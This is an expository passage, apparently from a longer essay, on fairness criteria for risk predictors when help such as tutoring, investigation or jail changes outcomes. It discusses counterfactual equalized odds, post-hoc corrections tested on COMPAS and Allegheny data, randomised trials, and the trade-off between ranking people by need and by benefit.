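Effective help causes a more serious problem. When staff see that tutoring works, they tend to give it to everyone who seems to need it, so estimates of how students would do without it depend on the few who don't get it. If one in ten H students goes without a tutor, each of them represents ten students. If only one in 100 goes without, ten students represent the whole profile, and the margin of error on its failure rate without tutoring is about 25 percentage points. If every H student gets a tutor, the records contain no evidence of how they would do without one.

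In the Allegheny data, Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20% of calls that workers were more than 99% likely to investigate, although keeping them made little difference to the results. They argue that a county doesn't need a risk score for a case it is certain to investigate. This makes sense if workers keep investigating those cases. But if a school district tutors only the students its predictor flags, the students who always had tutors before have the most to lose, and an audit that excluded them would not measure that loss.

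Teachers also know things that aren't in the records. Suppose the 100 H students without tutors were mostly those whose teachers knew they had help at home, and only 30 of the 100 failed. The new predictor would estimate a risk of 30% for H and 40% for L, and would flag the wrong profile. Strong tutoring caused the same mistake in the original predictor, but here it would happen even if tutoring had no effect.

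Mishler and colleagues point out that missing information matters less if staff already base most of their decisions on an existing predictor, because the records include its flags. However, the more closely staff follow the flags, the fewer flagged students go without a tutor. If the flag alone decides who gets a tutor, the school knows the reason for every decision but has no flagged students without tutors to learn from.

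### Correcting a predictor the school already has

A school that buys its predictor from a vendor usually can't retrain it. The 2021 paper therefore offers a correction that needs only each student's group and existing flag once it is in use. The correction changes some flags at random, using four probabilities. In each group, a flagged student keeps the flag with probability k, and an unflagged student gains one with probability g. If the original predictor flags a share r of a group's needy students, the corrected one flags

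k × r + g × (1 − r).

The same formula applies to students who would pass without a tutor. The method finds the four probabilities that minimise the number of errors while keeping the groups' rates within a chosen distance of each other. The user can weight a missed student more or less heavily than a needless flag. Since the errors and the rates are linear in the four probabilities, this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

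Estimating r is the difficult part because r depends on Y0. Mishler and colleagues use the same doubly robust method as in the Allegheny comparison. Its main advantage is that its error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted risk and the estimated chance of treatment. If both are somewhat wrong, the product is much smaller than either error. In simulations with samples of 100 to 20,000 people, the doubly robust version approached the best possible correction faster than a version that used predicted risks alone.

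In the tutoring model at a strength of 0.5, the original predictor flags 59% of needy students in the minority and 66% in the majority. If we require exact equality and weight both kinds of error equally, the correction does not change the minority's flags. In the majority, it removes 11% of flags and adds flags to 1.25% of unflagged students.

| | Original predictor | Corrected predictor |
|---|---|---|
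| Minority students flagged, of 1,200 in need | 708 (59%) | 708 (59%) |
| Majority students flagged, of 1,400 in need | 924 (66%) | 826 (59%) |
| Flagged among students who would pass alone | 10% | 10% |

The corrected predictor satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, but the correction benefits neither group. The minority's rate is still below its baseline of 60%, and the majority loses 98 flags that went to students in need. To flag more of the needy minority students whom the original predictor missed, the correction would have to flag unflagged students at random, most of whom would pass on their own.

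A predictor trained on Y0 could do much better. If it were as accurate about the outcome without help as the original is about the observed outcome, it would flag 80% of needy students in each group and 2,820 students in total, fewer than the 2,940 who originally had tutors. In this example, most of the gain comes from the training data, and the fairness constraint adds nothing.

### Results for COMPAS and Allegheny

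Mishler and colleagues tested their correction on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The data cover 5,278 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 3,175 of them Black and 2,103 white. The intervention here is jail, so being flagged is a burden, and Y0 is whether the person would reoffend within two years if released. The researchers allowed each error rate to differ by up to 0.05 between the two groups.

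| | Black defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, before | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged among those who would not reoffend | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| Not flagged among those who would reoffend | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The gap in false positive rates went from 0.18 to −0.03, and the gap in false negative rates went from −0.24 to −0.05. (The paper swaps the labels on these two pairs, as its rates for each group show.) The correction changed 9% of all flags and raised the overall error rate from 0.36 to 0.39. Requiring exact equality would have raised it to about 0.40.

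Most of the change in false positives came from flagging more white defendants who would not reoffend. The correction randomly changed 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels to high-risk and 9% of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low-risk. A school that used this method would have to explain to parents that their child had lost a flag through a random draw whose odds depended on race.

Mishler and colleagues present the COMPAS results as an illustration and avoid strong conclusions about the tool. The records they used to estimate Y0 contained only sex, age group, number of earlier crimes and seriousness of the charge, and judges know more than that. The data also didn't include who was released before trial, so the researchers counted anyone who left jail within three days as released.

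Equality can reduce accuracy more than it did here. In one of the researchers' simulations, the best possible predictor had gaps of 0.23 and 0.40, and removing them raised the error rate from 0.24 to 0.34. That is over 40% more errors, though the researchers don't consider the increase substantial.

Mishler and colleagues built a predictor for Allegheny of whether a case would be re-referred if it were not investigated, and flagged the riskiest 25% of cases. The gaps between Black and white children were small before any correction, at −0.02 for false positives and 0.09 for false negatives. The researchers then required both gaps to be at most 0.01 and varied the relative weight of the two errors. The corrected predictor flagged every case when a missed case counted more than twice as much as a false alarm, and almost none when a false alarm counted more than 1.5 times as much as a missed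 case.

Flagging everyone, or no one, always satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, because both groups then have the same error rates. The corrected predictor uses only a person's group and the original yes-or-no flag, so when one kind of error is weighted heavily enough, ignoring the flag minimizes the total weighted error. In the tutoring model, at a strength of 0.5, the correction would flag all 10,000 students once missing a student who needs help counted more than about six times as much as flagging one who doesn't. Many teachers might accept that ratio, but the district couldn't provide enough tutors. Mishler and colleagues would prefer to build the fairness constraint into training when no predictor exists yet, as in Allegheny.

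### Using trial data when help is routine

Many institutions assign help by a fixed rule, such as giving it to everyone who scores above a cut-off. Chen and colleagues note that reweighting untreated people can't work in that case, because nobody above the cut-off goes untreated. Pausing the help for a while would solve this, but it would leave the staff who provide it with nothing to do. A randomised trial provides the same information while keeping staff just as busy.

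Evaluators normally use only the trial's control group, because its members' outcomes show what happens without help. Chen and colleagues' method also uses the treated group. In a tutoring trial, for example, it first uses the control group to estimate each tutored student's risk of failing without a tutor. A tutored student with a risk of 0.4 then counts as 0.4 of a failure and 0.6 of a pass, regardless of the student's actual result. A second calculation starts from the tutored students' actual results and adjusts for the estimated effect of tutoring. The method then averages the results of the two calculations.

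The study tested this method on a trial of follow-up phone calls to 1,518 patients who had left a Michigan hospital. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than the index it was using. An evaluator using only the control group would need over 1,000 patients in the trial for an 80% chance of detecting the new model's modest advantage. With this method, 200 were enough. The result depends on good estimates of risk and effect, and the study compared the models' overall accuracy rather than their fairness between groups.

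A fairness check would probably need more people. In the tutoring model at a strength of 0.5, the gap between the groups' counterfactual true positive rates is 7 percentage points. If the district put a random tenth of its 10,000 students in a control group, the group would include about 120 needy minority students and 140 needy majority students. The margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points, so the district couldn't tell whether there was a gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the district would need almost 5,800 students in the control group.

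An audit of Y0 also avoids the problem Neher and Wolfson warned about, in which effective treatment makes an accurate model seem to exaggerate risk. Their software searches for subgroups in which a model performs differently, including ones nobody thought to check. Because it compares the model with doubly robust estimates of Y0, it relies on the same three assumptions as the correction.

### Withholding help to obtain data

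With a control group, some students go without help so that the school can learn from their outcomes. The better the tutoring works, the more these students lose, but strong tutoring also makes ordinary records misleading.

Suppose the strength is 0.75 in the school with two profiles, and the school now tutors all 1,000 H students and no L students, so 600 students fail each year. If it withheld tutoring from 50 H students chosen by lottery and tutored 50 L students instead, 30 more H students and 15 fewer L students would fail, for a total of 615. About 40 of the 50 untutored H students would fail, which is enough to keep H flagged. Without this control group, a predictor retrained on observed outcomes would flag L, and 900 students would fail the following year.

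Fifteen additional failures are far fewer than 300, but that doesn't justify the lottery to the 30 H students who fail because of it. Their school already knows that students like them need tutors. A lottery is easier to justify when there aren't enough tutors for everyone who needs one. In the tutoring model, 40% of the minority's needy students and 60% of the majority's had no tutor even before the predictor. A lottery there would change who gets help without reducing the amount. The district could also limit the lottery to students near the cut-off, where staff are least sure who needs help more, though this would provide little evidence about the students at highest risk.

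The university's ethics board waived patients' consent for the hospital trial and classed it as quality improvement because the trial randomised a service the hospital already provided. A school might seek a similar exemption for tutoring, but parents may object if their child had a tutor last year and loses one in a draw.

### The objection that equal rates make everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that decision policies bound by fairness criteria of this kind are almost always *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning there is another policy that uses no more resources and that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer. They state the theorem for the outcome under a decision such as college admission, but note that it extends to counterfactual equalized odds based on the outcome without that decision.

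The theorem requires a limit on the share of people who can receive the resource. Each stakeholder must assign a value to helping each person and judge a policy by the total. Stakeholders must agree on whether helping a given person is worthwhile and on how to rank people within a group, but they may weight the groups differently. Each group must contain people worth helping, and no large number of people can have exactly the same value.

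For such stakeholders, the best policies set one cut-off for each group. If needy students in both groups must have equal chances of getting a tutor, the minority's cut-off determines the majority's, and the number of tutors then fixes both. The school has nothing left to adjust, so students who would pass on their own will have equal chances only by coincidence.

The tutoring model is a simple example, although its yes-or-no flags don't meet the condition about values. Suppose again that the district keeps all 2,940 tutors and assigns any spare ones by lottery. With the corrected predictor and one lottery for everyone, 62.5% of needy students in each group have tutors. With the original predictor, the district could put 200 of the 568 spare tutors in a lottery for the minority and the rest in one for the majority.

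| | Corrected predictor | Original predictor, separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Needy minority students with tutors | 750 (62.5%) | 755 (62.9%) |
| Needy majority students with tutors | 875 (62.5%) | 956 (68.3%) |
| All tutors | 2,940 | 2,940 |

Anyone who wants as many needy students as possible to have tutors should prefer the right-hand column, whichever group they care about more. But in that column, a needy majority student has a better chance of getting a tutor than an equally needy minority student. Someone who thinks this is wrong in itself can't express that view as a sum of separate values for each student, so they aren't a stakeholder in the theorem's sense. Yet the argument for counterfactual equalized odds appeals to people who hold this view.

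The other conditions fit tutoring to varying degrees. Tutors are limited, and a predictor with dozens of inputs will rarely give many students the same value. People are less likely to agree on how to rank students within a group, because some would put those in greatest need first and others those who would gain most. The theorem also applies to exact equality and doesn't give the size of the loss. A school that tolerates a small gap, as the approximate version of the test allows, may lose nothing.

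The objection does not support the observational test, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for it. They propose instead deciding which outcomes matter, including any preference between groups, and choosing the policy expected to produce the best outcomes. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of what the decisions would cause, so it faces many of the same data problems.

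Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) showed in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that, when capacity is fixed, the loss can be very large if a predictor has much more information about one group than another. For example, a school might have 100 tutors and two groups of 1,000 students, with 100 students in need in each group. The predictor identifies every needy student in group 1 but can't distinguish between students in group 2, perhaps because they have just moved from schools that kept poor records.

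| Rule | Tutors for group 1 | Tutors for group 2 | Needy students reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as many needy students as possible | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal shares of needy students | 9 | 91 | 18 |
| Equal shares of achievable needy students | 50 | 50 | 55 |

To give needy students equal chances, the school must send 91 tutors to group 2, where nine in ten go to students who would pass anyway. If only 1% of each group were in need and there were ten tutors, equal chances would cut the number of needy students reached by a factor of about 50. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this factor has no upper limit.

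The last row is their proposed compromise. For each group, it counts only the needy students the school could reach if it gave that group all its tutors, which is 100 in group 1 and ten in group 2. Reaching half of those students in each group limits the loss, but leaves 95 of group 2's 100 needy students without a tutor. Better records for group 2 would help more than any of these rules.

### When need and benefit give different rankings

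A student who needs a tutor may not benefit from one. Suppose a school has 100 tutors, 100 students in each of three profiles, and good estimates of students' outcomes with and without tutoring. Suppose also that tutoring never causes a student to fail.

| Profile | Fail without a tutor | Fail with a tutor | Rescued if all have tutors | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, often absent | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0.11 |
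| Behind, attends regularly | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Slightly behind | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |

If the school ranks students by need, the tutors go to those who are far behind, reaching 90 needy students and rescuing ten. If it ranks them by benefit, the tutors go to those who are behind but attend regularly, reaching 60 needy students and rescuing 40.

Equal coverage of need can also produce unequal results. Suppose most of one group's needy students are far behind and most of the other's attend regularly. If half of the needy students in each group get tutors, the district satisfies the main requirement of counterfactual equalized odds, but tutoring rescues about 6% of the first group's needy students and 33% of the second's.

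Imai and Jiang (2020) proposed a criterion based on people's outcomes both with and without help in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They divide people into four types. For tutoring, these are students who would pass either way, fail either way, fail only without a tutor, or fail only with one. *Principal fairness* requires that, within each type, people in every group have the same chance of help. A school could give places to half of the students who would fail only without a tutor and to none of those who would fail either way, provided it did so in every group.

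Principal fairness can conflict with counterfactual equalized odds. In Imai and Jiang's invented example, a judge jails the same share of defendants in both groups, as principal fairness requires: 80% of those who would reoffend whether or not they were jailed, and 50% of those who would reoffend only if released. But among everyone who would reoffend if released, the judge jails 190 of 290 people (66%) in one group and 160 of 260 (62%) in the other, because the first group has more people who would reoffend either way.

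Principal fairness guarantees counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same outcome without help, both groups are equally likely to have a bad outcome with help. For tutoring that never harms, this condition is that tutoring is equally strong in both groups, which is an assumption of the tutoring model. The randomised trials were too small to establish whether real tutoring is equally strong in both groups.

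Need is easier to measure than response to help. A control group shows how many students fail without a tutor. But Kallus and Zhou proved in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* that even a randomised trial generally can't show what share of the students who would respond to a tutor get one, unless one assumes that help never harms.

*Triage scores* avoid part of this problem. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assigns a value to each decision for each of the four types and chooses the decisions with the highest expected value. An ordinary risk score is the special case in which the value does not depend on the outcome with help. To estimate the expected value from data, the paper requires the value of a decision to be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the outcome with help and one that depends on the outcome without it.

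This restricts how a school can value the effects of tutoring. If rescuing a student counts as 1, and tutoring someone whose result won't change counts as 0, then causing a student to fail must count as −1. A school that considered this harm worse than a missed rescue would need to know how many students were harmed, which the data don't show.

A school could score the three profiles by giving one point for each rescue and v points for each needy student who gets a tutor. The average score is 0.10 + 0.9 × v for a student who is far behind and 0.40 + 0.6 × v for one who is behind but attends regularly. The students who are far behind come first only if v is greater than 1, which means the school values reaching a needy student more than preventing a failure.

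Research mostly favours ranking people by how much they would benefit from help rather than by their risk, if benefit can be estimated. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk usually did better than choosing at random. Helping those with the largest estimated benefit did better still, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for people at high risk. But learning who benefits was much harder than learning who was at risk, and part of the advantage came from simulating more accurate estimates than were available.

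*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) found a similar difference. It compared two rules, one that accounted for the unrecorded reasons people had received treatment and one that ignored them. The rules agreed on who would be worst off without treatment but disagreed on who would gain most from it, so they made different decisions for 25.8% of people. A school with imperfect records may therefore rank students fairly well by need but badly by how much they would benefit from help.

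### The case for serving need regardless

Some services have a duty to respond to need even when their help might not work. Mishler and colleagues point out that child welfare workers must investigate if a child appears to be in danger, whatever the chance that an investigation will prevent the harm. Schools may feel a similar obligation to a student who is about to fail.

Tutoring can also help a student without changing the recorded outcome. A student who still fails algebra may have learned some of it, or become more willing to come to school. Kallus and Zhou likewise note that job training can benefit people in ways the programme doesn't measure. They argue that if one group's non-responders get training more often than another's, the first group is getting more of the benefit of the doubt. In the Chicago trials, the same tutoring greatly reduced maths failures but had little measurable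 effect on graduation, so a student's place in a ranking by benefit could depend on which outcome the school chose.

Few public services have ranked people purely by expected results. Liu and colleagues describe research on American housing vouchers that found priority categories reflected a mix of health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help. Replacing such rules with a ranking by benefit would change the programme's purpose as well as its efficiency.

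Estimated benefit also depends on the help a school already offers. A student who is often absent may gain little from algebra sessions but a lot from help with transport or a problem at home. Ranking students by how much they would benefit from tutoring would put that student near the bottom, while ranking by need would put the student near the top, where an adviser could see that they needed something other than a tutor.
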